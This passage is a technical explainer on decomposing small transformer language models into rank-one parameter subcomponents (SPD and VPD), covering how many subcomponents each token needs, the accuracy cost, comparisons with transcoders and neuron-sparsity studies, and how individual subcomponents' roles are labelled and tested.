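| Layer 2 value | The 9 | 5.05 | 11 |

The importances at other positions were almost all zero. The main exception was the first layer's key subcomponent, which was also important at about 18% of random tokens. The second value matrix probably needs more subcomponents because it has to carry the identity of the copied token, and a single direction isn't enough to distinguish 128 tokens. A greedy version of singular value decomposition needed more pieces to match the model's output.

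The researchers also worked out how the first step finds the previous token. The key subcomponent makes each token's key match the position code of the token after it. To check this, they left out the position code when computing the query for the token after the marker, and that token's attention to the marker fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

This is good evidence that SPD found the main steps. With all unimportant subcomponents removed at once, the reconstruction loss was only about 0.0001, though this is less impressive than it seems because the training loss included the same test. The attention patterns in the second layer were also very close to the original ones (a KL divergence of 0.002), but in the first layer the divergence was 0.385. This larger divergence may be harmless if it comes from positions that the final prediction doesn't use, but it could also mean that the decomposed model reaches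 the answer in a somewhat different way.

Counting subcomponents can mislead in attention layers too. If a head's query and key matrices have no important subcomponents at any position, removing the unimportant ones makes all its attention scores zero. The head then spreads its attention evenly, so it still moves information despite the count of zero. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* notes that the true mechanisms are hard to establish even for small transformers, and that most of its evidence comes from ablations. It also applies SPD to GPT-2 small, which a later section covers.

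### Why toy models are an easier test

Knowing the answer also makes a toy model easier to decompose. Braun and colleagues often needed extensive tuning before APD found the correct solution, and they could tell when it had. A researcher decomposing a language model has to choose the settings without this help. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using the few parts of a language model whose mechanisms are usually known as a check. For example, the embedding matrix should have one mechanism for each vocabulary entry. They left this matrix out when they decomposed the example model in 2026, so that run does not include this check.

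Tests on toy models also did not show how much the choice of ablations matters. Bushnaq and colleagues report that random masking was enough in many toy settings but had several faults on language models. They say they had underestimated the importance of the worst masks, which is why VPD adds an adversary.

The number of idle parts probably explains some of this. In the earlier example of idle parts that each add or subtract 0.1, the worst error for n parts is √(3n) times the typical error under random masks. The five-feature model has four idle columns when one feature is active, which would give a factor of about 3.5. With 10,000 idle parts, the factor is about 170. So a decomposition that does well on random masks in a toy model will usually do reasonably well on the worst masks too, but in a language model, one that does well on random masks could still have much larger errors on the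 worst ones.

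## Measuring how much of a small language model one token needs

Researchers have no list of a language model's true mechanisms to check a decomposition against, so they judge it by how few of its pieces a token needs and how little the output changes when the others are removed. Bushnaq and colleagues measured both on the 67-million-parameter model from earlier sections, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

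### Counting subcomponents

Each layer started with 9,728 subcomponents: 3,072 for the up matrix, 3,584 for the down matrix, 1,024 each for the value and output matrices, and 512 each for the query and key matrices. By the end of training, 9,972 of the 38,912 were in use, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, 205 had an importance above 0.

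| Layer | Allowed | In use | Needed per token | Share of those in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The 2.1% is a share of the subcomponents in use, not of the model's parameters. As a share of all 38,912 subcomponents it would be 0.5%, but starting with more subcomponents that end up idle would lower that figure. The 2.1% also means that the average subcomponent in use matters at about one token in 50, though some matter far more often. In the second layer, one key subcomponent is important at 99.8% of tokens and one query subcomponent at 96.7%.

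The second layer also has the fewest subcomponents in use, with only 15 in its query matrix. That matrix is 768 by 768, and trained matrices nearly always have full rank, so 15 rank-one pieces can make up only a small part of it. The rest must be in subcomponents that hardly any token needs, or in the leftover matrix Δ. If the decomposition is right, most of this matrix is unused on practically every text.

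The count of 205 applies to one position. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, each with its own set of needed subcomponents, so a single prediction can depend on many more than 205. Some of the 205 may matter only to the prediction at a later position.

### Counting numbers instead of pieces

Writing down the 205 needed pieces takes between about 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, or 1.1% to 2.8% of the 28.3 million parameters in the 24 matrices. The lower figure would apply if all the pieces were attention pieces, which take 1,536 numbers each, and the higher figure if all were MLP pieces, which take 3,840 each.

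This saving applies only to one token at a time. By the same arithmetic, all 9,972 subcomponents in use take 15 to 38 million numbers, so the full set contains about as many numbers as the original weights.

A token needs only 8.5 rank-one subcomponents per matrix on average, so the matrices it uses can have a lower rank. The percentage doesn't mean that 97% or more of the individual weights could be zero, because even one subcomponent usually has nonzero values throughout its matrix.

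The decomposition leaves out the embedding table, which holds about 58% of the model's parameters. Looking up a token uses one row of the table, but scoring the possible next tokens uses every row. If we count the whole table as used, one token needs well over half of the model.

### The price in accuracy

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with different sets of subcomponents and measured the cross-entropy on held-out text. All rows below except the first leave out Δ.

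| What is present | Cross-entropy | Typical probability of the correct token | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 1 in 15.0 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 1 in 15.2 | 82% |
| Random masks on unimportant ones | 2.84 | 1 in 17.1 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 1 in 18.9 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 1 in 19.1 | 11% |
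| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 1 in 19.9 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 1 in 20.5 | 8% |

"Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of the target model's total training compute that had been spent when it had the same cross-entropy as the ablated model. The target model trained for 100,000 steps of equal size, so 12% means that the ablated model predicts text about as well as the target model did after 12,000 steps.

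An increase of only 0.23 in cross-entropy corresponds to a large loss of training compute because most of the improvement in training comes early. A model that gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability scores about 10.8. The target model went from roughly there to 2.94 in the first 12% of training, and needed the other 88% to reach 2.71. The needed subcomponents alone therefore keep 97% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing, but only match the score it reached with 12% of its training compute. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one would be misleading.

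Compute recovered is also hard to compare between models. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published value, 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units that replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4. Their method did about as well or better while decomposing every layer, but they warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute equally efficiently. The small model was trained on about 780 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so usually considered efficient. Its training curve was probably very flat by the end, so even a tiny loss of accuracy means losing a large share of the compute. For example, leaving out Δ raises cross-entropy by just 0.01 but loses 18% of the compute.

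The rows with different thresholds show that the subcomponents with the lowest importances contribute little. Dropping all those with importances between 0 and 0.1 raises cross-entropy by only 0.01, so somewhat fewer than 205 subcomponents would do nearly as well.

The unimportant subcomponents still contribute something as a group. Cross-entropy rises by 0.12 from the row for all subcomponents to the row for random masks, which remove half of the unimportant subcomponents' contribution on average. It rises by another 0.10 in the row for importance above 0, where they are absent.

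### What a determined adversary can do

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran adversarial searches of different lengths on a batch of 128 texts, with the same masks for every text.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the ablated model gives tokens sampled from the target model about 44% of their original probability, on a geometric average. At 3.84, it gives them about 2%. Uniform guessing would have a divergence of around 8 from the target model, so after 160 steps the ablated model is much worse than uniform guessing. It must be putting almost all of the probability on tokens that are very unlikely under the target model.

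Bushnaq and colleagues had the model write text with the 20-step masks applied, and the output wasn't entirely nonsensical. They attribute this to the protected subcomponents, which the adversary can't alter.

At least part of the collapse probably comes from flaws that recur across texts, because the adversary had to use the same masks for all 128 texts. Complete robustness may be too strict a demand, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible, and they list the lack of robustness as a limitation of their work.

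### How far the small number holds up

About 205 subcomponents per token are enough to run the model with cross-entropy 0.23 higher than the original's, and the output usually changes only modestly when the others are partly removed at random. Even with the higher cross-entropy, most of what the model has learned about predicting text is preserved in matrices of very low rank, chosen separately for each token.

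The other 9,767 subcomponents in use can still matter at that token. Removing them all makes the prediction measurably worse, and removing the wrong selection destroys it. A decomposition required to match the target model to within 0.01 would presumably need more subcomponents per token, but the published results don't include such a run.

The number also depends on the weight of the importance penalty. A claim like "the model uses 2% of its subcomponents" therefore describes only one point on a trade-off, and should be reported with the cross-entropy at that point.

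### Comparison with transcoders

Whether 205 is a small number for this accuracy depends on what other methods achieve. Transcoders are the natural comparison, although they don't identify parameters of the target model at all. Each unit of a transcoder reads one direction of an MLP's input and writes one direction to its output, and only a few units are active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds on the same target model:

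- A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP.
- A cross-layer transcoder also writes to the outputs of later MLPs, so one unit can do a job that would otherwise take several.

They replaced all four MLPs at once and compared the increase in cross-entropy with the number of active units or subcomponents. Counting these fairly is difficult because a per-layer transcoder unit has 1,536 parameters while an MLP subcomponent has 3,840, and VPD needs pieces from two matrices to do what the transcoder does with one piece. They therefore counted active pieces per module, active pieces per reconstructed MLP, and total active parameters. On all three counts, VPD increased cross-entropy less than the transcoders did at a given level of sparsity.

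But the test measured the model's final output, which VPD's subcomponents are trained to preserve, whereas transcoders are usually trained to match the activations at each layer. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this was arguably unfair to the transcoders, so they trained new ones to match the target model's output probabilities.

Replacing an MLP with a transcoder changes the activations that reach the next MLP, so the replacement can be done in three ways. In the "error-propagating" version, each transcoder receives the altered activations. In the "clean-input" version, each receives the original model's activations. In the "single-layer" version, only one MLP is replaced at a time. If the transcoders reproduced their MLPs exactly, all three versions would give the same result.

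| Method | Increase in cross-entropy in the test it trained for | Increase in a different test |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders, clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with propagated errors |
| Per-layer transcoders, single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 across all three tests | 0.32–0.42 across all three tests |

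VPD is no longer more accurate than the transcoders. With 16 active units per layer, for instance, clean-input transcoders raised cross-entropy by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders did badly when the test differed from their training. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that they had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of imitating each MLP. Cross-layer transcoders had the same problem.

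VPD's stability is good evidence that its pieces depend less on one particular way of running the model. Part of this stability may come from more varied training, since VPD masks a random selection of matrices at every step, while each transcoder was trained under only one set of conditions. A transcoder trained under all three might also be more stable. The transcoders were also trained on only 500 million tokens, compared with about 13 billion for VPD, which would matter if they were still improving. VPD's developers made these comparisons, so an independent repetition with equally well-tuned transcoders would be useful.

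### Adding capacity

The count of 205 would mean very little if one could lower it at will through the feature splitting described in the previous section. To test VPD for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as the main run, from about 19,500 to 156,000.

The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four, and sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. Most of the extra subcomponents went unused. In per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, by contrast, as the number of available units rose from about 4,000 to 32,000, the number in use grew roughly in proportion.

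These counts are lower than the 9,972 given earlier, even though one of the four runs is the main run. The capacity test counts a subcomponent as in use if it is active at least once per million tokens. Taken literally, this rule should count at least as many subcomponents as the earlier one, which requires an average importance above one in a million. A subcomponent can only reach that average if its importance is above 0 on more than one token in a million. The test probably ignores importances below some unstated threshold. This doesn't affect the flat trend, but it does affect the percentage. 205 would be about 3% of 6,500 to 7,000, though a stricter threshold would also lower the 205.

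Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for splitting directly. For each piece in a smaller decomposition, they counted the matches in a larger one, where a match is a piece whose write vector has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original's. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of units had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that many had split. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

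The second result is weaker than it looks because VPD's write vectors differ a lot between runs. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no match, and a subcomponent without a match can't be counted as split. The fact that the number of subcomponents in use stayed flat is better evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models with known mechanisms and a small language model trained on simple stories.

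### Agreement between training runs

If a network had one correct set of pieces, decompositions trained from different random starting values should all find that set. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. For every vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in another run, then averaged the cosines of these best matches. A score of 1 would mean that every vector reappeared in the same direction.

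| What they compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD components, after clustering | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 |

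VPD's scores are well above those before training, which were about 0.13 for single vectors and 0.01 for whole subcomponents. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so a typical subcomponent has no close counterpart in another run. Clustering subcomponents into larger components barely helps.

The training objective seems to explain much of this. Per-layer transcoders drop from 0.81 to 0.44 when trained on the final output instead of each layer's activations. Many different sets of internal pieces can probably produce nearly the same output, but fewer can also match the activations at every layer.

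Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much weight to give these scores. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions rather than a single true one. This is possible, since the matrix W from the first section also has several exact decompositions. But weak agreement could also mean that training often stops at mediocre solutions, and the poor robustness to long adversarial searches fits that explanation just as well. Either way, it is safer to say that some set of about 205 pieces is enough for a token than that the model needs these particular 205.

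### How few neurons fire

Before anyone decomposed a transformer's parameters, researchers had measured sparsity in transformers, mostly by counting the neurons that fire. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, studied T5, a family of language models with ReLU neurons. Before training, about half of the neurons in T5-Base had nonzero outputs, as one would expect from random weights. After training, an average of 2.7% did, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%.

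Li and colleagues examined the first layer on about 410,000 tokens and found that every neuron fired at least occasionally, so the sparse activity wasn't because most neurons had stopped working. However, 93.5% of the neurons fired on less than a tenth of the tokens. Wider models had more active neurons, but a smaller percentage of their neurons were active.

T5-Base's MLPs have the same dimensions as those in the 67-million-parameter model. In a layer with 3,072 neurons, 2.7% is about 83 neurons, or 166 rank-one pieces across the two MLP matrices. VPD uses only 51 subcomponents per layer on average, including those for attention. The comparison is rough because the models differ and because it ignores how ablation affects the output. Removing an inactive ReLU neuron's column in the down matrix leaves the output unchanged, whereas keeping only VPD's 51 subcomponents per layer raises cross-entropy.

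A neuron can fire without affecting the output, and sparse firing doesn't necessarily mean that neurons have specialised in a useful way. Li and colleagues also trained an image transformer on random labels, and in every layer fewer than 10% of its neurons were active. They suspect that the training process causes much of the sparsity. The number of active neurons is therefore weak evidence for separable mechanisms, and ablation is a better test.

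Some recent models still use ReLU or its square. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, found that 92.7% of MLP activations were exactly zero in the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. In a 162-million-parameter model, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. But most current language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU, that almost never output exactly zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports 94.8% zeros for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU and 0.0002% for the same model with SiLU. Some of the zeros in the ReLU model probably come from dead neurons, because many rows of its weights were close to zero.

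For smooth activation functions, one has to remove small activations and see whether performance suffers. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, kept the largest activations in each MLP, set the rest to zero, and looked for the highest share of activations they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the model's original accuracy, averaged over nine benchmark tasks.

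| Model | Share of MLP neuron activations removable |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 50% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 59% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 69% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 74% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 52% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 66% |

These models need a quarter to a half or more of their neuron activations, much more than VPD's 2%, but the tests differ. Szatkowski and colleagues chose which activations to remove by size alone and consider their figures a lower bound on the possible sparsity. They also allowed only a 1% loss of accuracy, while using only VPD's 205 subcomponents makes predictions clearly worse. Their test is more lenient in another respect, because benchmark accuracy can stay the same when the output probabilities change.

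The removable share tends to rise with model size, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 72%, more than the 32-billion-parameter version. The share also varies considerably between tasks. If subcomponents follow the same trend with size, larger models might need a smaller share of them for each token, but the 2.1% comes from a single small model, so it doesn't show how the share changes with size.

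## Working out what each part does

Knowing that a token needs about 205 subcomponents doesn't tell us what any of them does. Researchers can work out a subcomponent's role in four steps:

1. Collect passages in which the subcomponent is causally important at some token.
2. Collect passages in which it is strongly active at some token but not important there.
3. Find what separates the two groups and write a short label.
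4. Ablate the subcomponent and check that the model changes where the label predicts, and only there.

The second step helps avoid labels that are too broad. A subcomponent can respond to nearly every "is" and "was" in a text but affect the output at only a few of them, as a case below shows.

Bushnaq and colleagues studied a few attention subcomponents of their 67-million-parameter model by hand. They labelled the rest automatically, without the ablation step.

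### Labels written by a language model

The labels come from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google language model. It labelled the 10,000 subcomponents that are important at the most tokens, which leaves out only those too rarely important to label reliably. For each one, the prompt contained:

- up to 30 randomly chosen passages of 41 tokens, centred on a token where the subcomponent's importance was above 0.1, with its importance and activation there
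- tables of the tokens that most often occur at these positions, and of the tokens the model predicts next
- the subcomponent's matrix and layer, and how often it is important.

The prompt also explained how to interpret the sign of an activation. Flipping the signs of both U and V leaves a rank-one piece unchanged, so an activation's sign has no meaning by itself. However, opposite signs on different kinds of text may indicate that the piece has two different functions. Gemini returned a label of about eight words and a short explanation.

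Many subcomponents of the second layer's attention matrices have easily recognizable roles. One key subcomponent responds only to line breaks and the end-of-text marker. One value subcomponent responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another mostly to words about time, such as "December" and "2002". An output subcomponent responds to the titles and introductions of texts, particularly of scientific papers. Others depend on position instead of meaning, such as three key subcomponents that are important almost exclusively on the first few tokens of a text.

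Bushnaq and colleagues report several labelling errors. Two query subcomponents tend to be active just after the first token of a text, but their labels don't mention this at all, possibly because the prompt lists tokens without their positions in the text. Another label omits that its subcomponent is important when the model is about to predict a pronoun. One subcomponent sometimes responds to words outside LaTeX formulas, such as "Appendix" and "proof", which slightly contradicts its label. They came across these errors while studying particular subcomponents and don't estimate how common such errors are among the 10,000 labels.

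The method also makes one kind of error likely, because Gemini received importance and activation values only for tokens where the subcomponent was important. It therefore couldn't properly compare these tokens with those where the subcomponent was active but not important.

### Finding the example that does not belong

The intruder test measures whether the passages for one subcomponent have something in common, without using a label. A language model judge sees several passages where the subcomponent is important and one intruder where it isn't, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues chose intruders with a density of activations similar to that of the other passages, so the judge couldn't identify them by density alone.

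The same test was run on transcoders, using their units' activations instead of causal importances. For VPD, the judge did much worse when every importance above 0 counted than when only those above 0.1 did. With the 0.1 threshold, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained to match each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

The threshold is reasonable because dropping importances below 0.1 raises the ablated model's cross-entropy by only 0.01. The transcoders in this comparison also keep only their strongest activations. But the result means VPD's subcomponents are only about as coherent as the units of an ordinary transcoder.

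A subcomponent can score well on the intruder test and still have a wrong label, because the judge never sees the label. The test is also of little use for a subcomponent that is important almost everywhere. Its passages are practically a random sample of text, so they have nothing in common for the judge to notice.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Labels for query and key subcomponents are hard to interpret separately, because a query affects attention only through the keys it meets. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split each attention score into contributions from pairs of subcomponents. The score that head h gives to position t′ from position t, before softmax, is

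score = Σ (V_c · x_t) × (U_c · R_τ U_c′) × (V_c′ · x_t′),

with the sum running over every query subcomponent c and every key subcomponent c′. Here x_t and x_t′ are the activations entering the layer at the two positions. U_c and U_c′ are the parts of the write vectors that belong to head h. R_τ is a rotation that depends on the distance τ between the positions, because the model encodes position by rotating its queries and keys. The formula leaves out a constant scaling factor.

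The first factor is how strongly the query subcomponent reads the current token, and the last is how strongly the key subcomponent reads the earlier one. The middle factor is how well the two subcomponents fit together at the distance between those tokens. If the readings are 2 and 3 and the middle factor is 0.4 for the previous token, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. If the middle factor is −0.1 five tokens back, the pair subtracts 0.6 for the same readings. If the key reading is 0, the pair adds nothing, whatever the query reading is.

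The second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 query-key pairs per head, and few of them matter on any one text. Softmax turns the scores into attention, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result. A pair therefore affects attention only if its contribution differs between earlier positions.

Bushnaq and colleagues use two measures based on this formula. The static interaction strength is the middle factor multiplied by the lengths of the two read vectors. Its sign accounts for whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative where that subcomponent is important. They standardize this measure within each head, because each head has its own softmax. The data-dependent interaction strength is the pair's term in the sum on a particular text.

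### Attending to the previous token

Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model it is head 1 of the second layer (the heads are numbered 0 to 5), which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend substantially to that token.

The largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent in this layer are also the most often important, on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both have their largest weights in head 1 and substantial weights in other heads. In head 1 and other heads, their static interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. One would expect this pattern from a mechanism for attending to recent tokens.

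Bushnaq and colleagues then ablated the layer's query subcomponents one at a time on a set of prompts. For most of them, average attention barely changed. Only removing the one that is nearly always important greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. They also subtracted just this pair's contribution from the attention scores, which destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had a moderate or strong amount of it.

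Together, these results are strong evidence for the pair's role, and they show that this one computation involves most of the layer's heads.

A model might use several heads to look at the same token because each head can read at most 128 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so several heads together can carry more information forward. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that different heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. The heads' read directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less, and their write directions overlapped about as much or slightly more. This fits the idea that the heads carry mostly different information, but the effects are very weak.

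### Attending to punctuation further back

The same query subcomponent interacts with a second key subcomponent, which is important at 16% of tokens. This key responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and a few common words such as "the" and "and". The interaction is strongest at longer distances, so it directs attention back to the last boundary in the text.

The heads differ in how far back they attend to boundaries. Head 4 can attend to a boundary many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 only a few tokens back, and head 2 weakly and only over very short distances. Head 1 mainly makes boundary tokens attend to themselves, and head 3 seems to respond to a smaller set of boundaries.

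To see what information this attention moves, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for value subcomponents that tend to be important at the same tokens as the punctuation key. They found more than a dozen, with separate ones for opening brackets, closing delimiters, commas and semicolons, and line breaks with indentation. They guess that this information helps the model close a bracket, continue a list in the same style or detect whether a token is inside a quotation, but they didn't trace what later layers do with the values.

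The evidence for this case is weaker than for the previous-token case. It comes from how the weights interact and from contributions to attention scores on example prompts, rather than from ablating the key subcomponent.

It also shows that what the query subcomponent does depends on the key subcomponent it is paired with. With one key, it attends to the previous token, and with another, it attends to punctuation. In attention layers, it is often better to label the pair than either subcomponent alone.

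### "It is" and "there is"

Another query subcomponent is active on most linking verbs (verbs that connect a subject to a description), such as "is", "was", "seems", "remain" and "exists". Its automated label describes it as responding to verbs of existence and state.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a narrower role for this part by comparing the verbs where it was important with those where it was only active. It is usually important when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem" or "it appears likely", but usually not when the verb follows "she", "he" or "they", even though its activation is as high or nearly as high there.

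The pair formula explains this. The query subcomponent affects attention only if an earlier token has a matching key, and it interacts strongly with just two key subcomponents. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". In "she is", both key readings are low, so the query subcomponent changes the attention scores very little and the model doesn't need it.

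This computation is less spread out than the other two. The query subcomponent has its largest weights in heads 3 and 5 and negligible weights elsewhere, and the interactions are also strongest in head 3.

The two keys overlap but aren't interchangeable. The "it" key responds both to an "it" with no real referent ("It is unusual") and to an ordinary pronoun ("It is mine"). It also responds to the "it" in "make it probable", which the "there" key doesn't. Both keys tend to be important together with value subcomponents for pronouns and for "it" and "there" as dummy subjects. One value subcomponent, for "there", "where" and "here", shows this pattern only with the "there" key.

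The detector makes mistakes. For example, a linking verb late in a text can attend back to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this happens because the second layer is too early for a better detector or because the whole model is too small. A label for this pair should include such mistakes, since it is meant to describe what the network does, not the grammatical rule it roughly follows.

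### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A mechanism can involve several matrices, so some roles belong to groups of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues look for groups that give the shortest description of which parts the model needs across a dataset. The cost of a grouping is

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of token positions where group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group counts as important wherever any of its members has an importance above 0.01. Each time this happens, it takes log₂ k bits to name the group and a further amount proportional to rᵢ to write out its matrices. The constant α sets how much the second part matters.

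Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits. Two single subcomponents are each important at 100 positions, 90 of which they share. Keeping them apart takes 200 × (10 + α) bits. The merged group is important at 110 positions and takes 110 × (10 + 2α) bits. Merging therefore takes fewer bits if α is below 45. If the two subcomponents shared only 50 positions, α would have to be below 5.

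The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time to minimize an objective. It picks each merge at random, with a strong preference for the few that give the lowest objective, because always taking the lowest could lead to a poor grouping later. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

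Some of the resulting components make sense. One combines value subcomponents from the second and third layers, all of which are important mainly on opening angle brackets. But the method has several weaknesses:

- It counts only subcomponents that are important at the same position. In an induction head, the query works at one token and the key at another, so the method could fail to group them.
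- Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and the example shows how much the result can depend on it.
- Being important together isn't the same as working together. Two unrelated subcomponents may both be needed in computer code.

The last problem is worst for subcomponents that are important everywhere. If two of them are important at all N positions, merging them lowers the cost by N log₂ k, regardless of α or what the two do. The method will therefore tend to put such subcomponents in one group. That would be correct for the previous-token query and key, but not for every other subcomponent that is always on.

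### Athletes and sports in GPT-2 small

In the three attention cases, the evidence for a subcomponent's role is mostly a change in attention. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* instead links subcomponents to a change in a prediction. The researchers decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model correctly predicts the last word of both.

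Most of the model is idle on just two sentences, so training can put new computations into the unused weights. For example, a few pieces in the last layer could write "golf" to the output. To discourage this, the researchers also trained with only some of the original layers replaced by their decomposed versions at a time. A new computation then can't rely on its own decomposed layer being present, and it may clash with the original weights in the other layers.

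They found 96 important subcomponents for the two sentences together. Three in the first MLP stood out. Two are important only for the Bryant sentence, on the tokens "obe" (from "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one only for the Woods sentence, on "Woods". The researchers suppressed each of them in the original model with

W ← W − (u · Wv) u vᵀ,

where u and v are the subcomponent's write and read vectors, scaled to length 1. This removes everything the matrix does from that read direction to that write direction, including anything other subcomponents contribute there.

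Suppressing a sentence's own directions sharply reduced the probability of the right sport but had little effect on other examples, including a set of 100 facts written by GPT-5. For Bryant, the drop was largest when the researchers suppressed the directions for both names. They suggest that "Kobe" alone points to basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name.

The researchers describe these subcomponents as corresponding to "golf" and "basketball", but their test supports a narrower label. After the suppression, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". The "golf" subcomponent seems to link the athlete to his sport rather than represent the concept of golf. The study doesn't establish whether the model also uses it for other golfers or for other facts about Woods.

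The study also compared its result with causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores parts of the activations to see which ones bring the answer back. Causal tracing suggested that one could edit the fact in any of the first six MLPs. But on the Bryant sentence, the model still gave the answer after the researchers removed the whole MLP layer that looked best for editing, and they conclude that the fact isn't stored there. The removal shows that the layer isn't necessary for this answer, though another layer could be doing the same job. The same test can't confirm that the fact is in the first MLP, because removing that layer breaks the entire model.

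The evidence so far covers two facts, and the researchers acknowledge that it is qualitative and specific to the task. They also trained the decomposition without adversarial masks, and according to Bushnaq and colleagues, no earlier use of SPD measured whether the output survives adversarial ablations. A search might therefore find permitted masks under which the 96 subcomponents are not enough.

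### Testing a label with numbers

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) turned the last step of the procedure into a score. They worked with single weights in the MLPs of several small models, including the Python model by Gao and colleagues in which about 99% of the weights are zero.

The researchers set each nonzero weight to zero, one at a time, and measured how much every prediction changed. For each weight, they gave a language model the positions that accounted for 90% of the total change, along with the eight tokens on either side. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a rule for when the weight should matter. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

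They then tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere and restoring it only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (CE_rule − CE_full) / (CE_removed − CE_full)

CE_full is the cross-entropy of the intact model, CE_removed is the cross-entropy with the weight removed everywhere, and CE_rule is the cross-entropy with the weight restored only where the rule applies. The inverse uses the same formula as the recovery but restores the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

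For example, suppose removing a weight raises cross-entropy from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers cross-entropy to 2.3402, a recovery of 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else instead lowers cross-entropy to 2.3408, an inverse of 0.2. The score is 0.8, so the rule passes. The "import" rule did better, with a recovery of 1.0 and an inverse of 0.0.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
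|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report in their abstract that 12 to 31% of weights have a single short description. Their detailed results for the sparse models don't match this range exactly, and about 10 to 15% of weights pass the strictest test. These percentages count only nonzero weights. Among weights whose removal changes cross-entropy by at least 0.0001, about a quarter pass the strictest test in the sparse models.

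The difference between sparse and dense models is more reliable than the exact pass rates. Using another language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models ranked in the same order. The near-zero rates for dense models also support breaking those models into other pieces before working out what each piece does.

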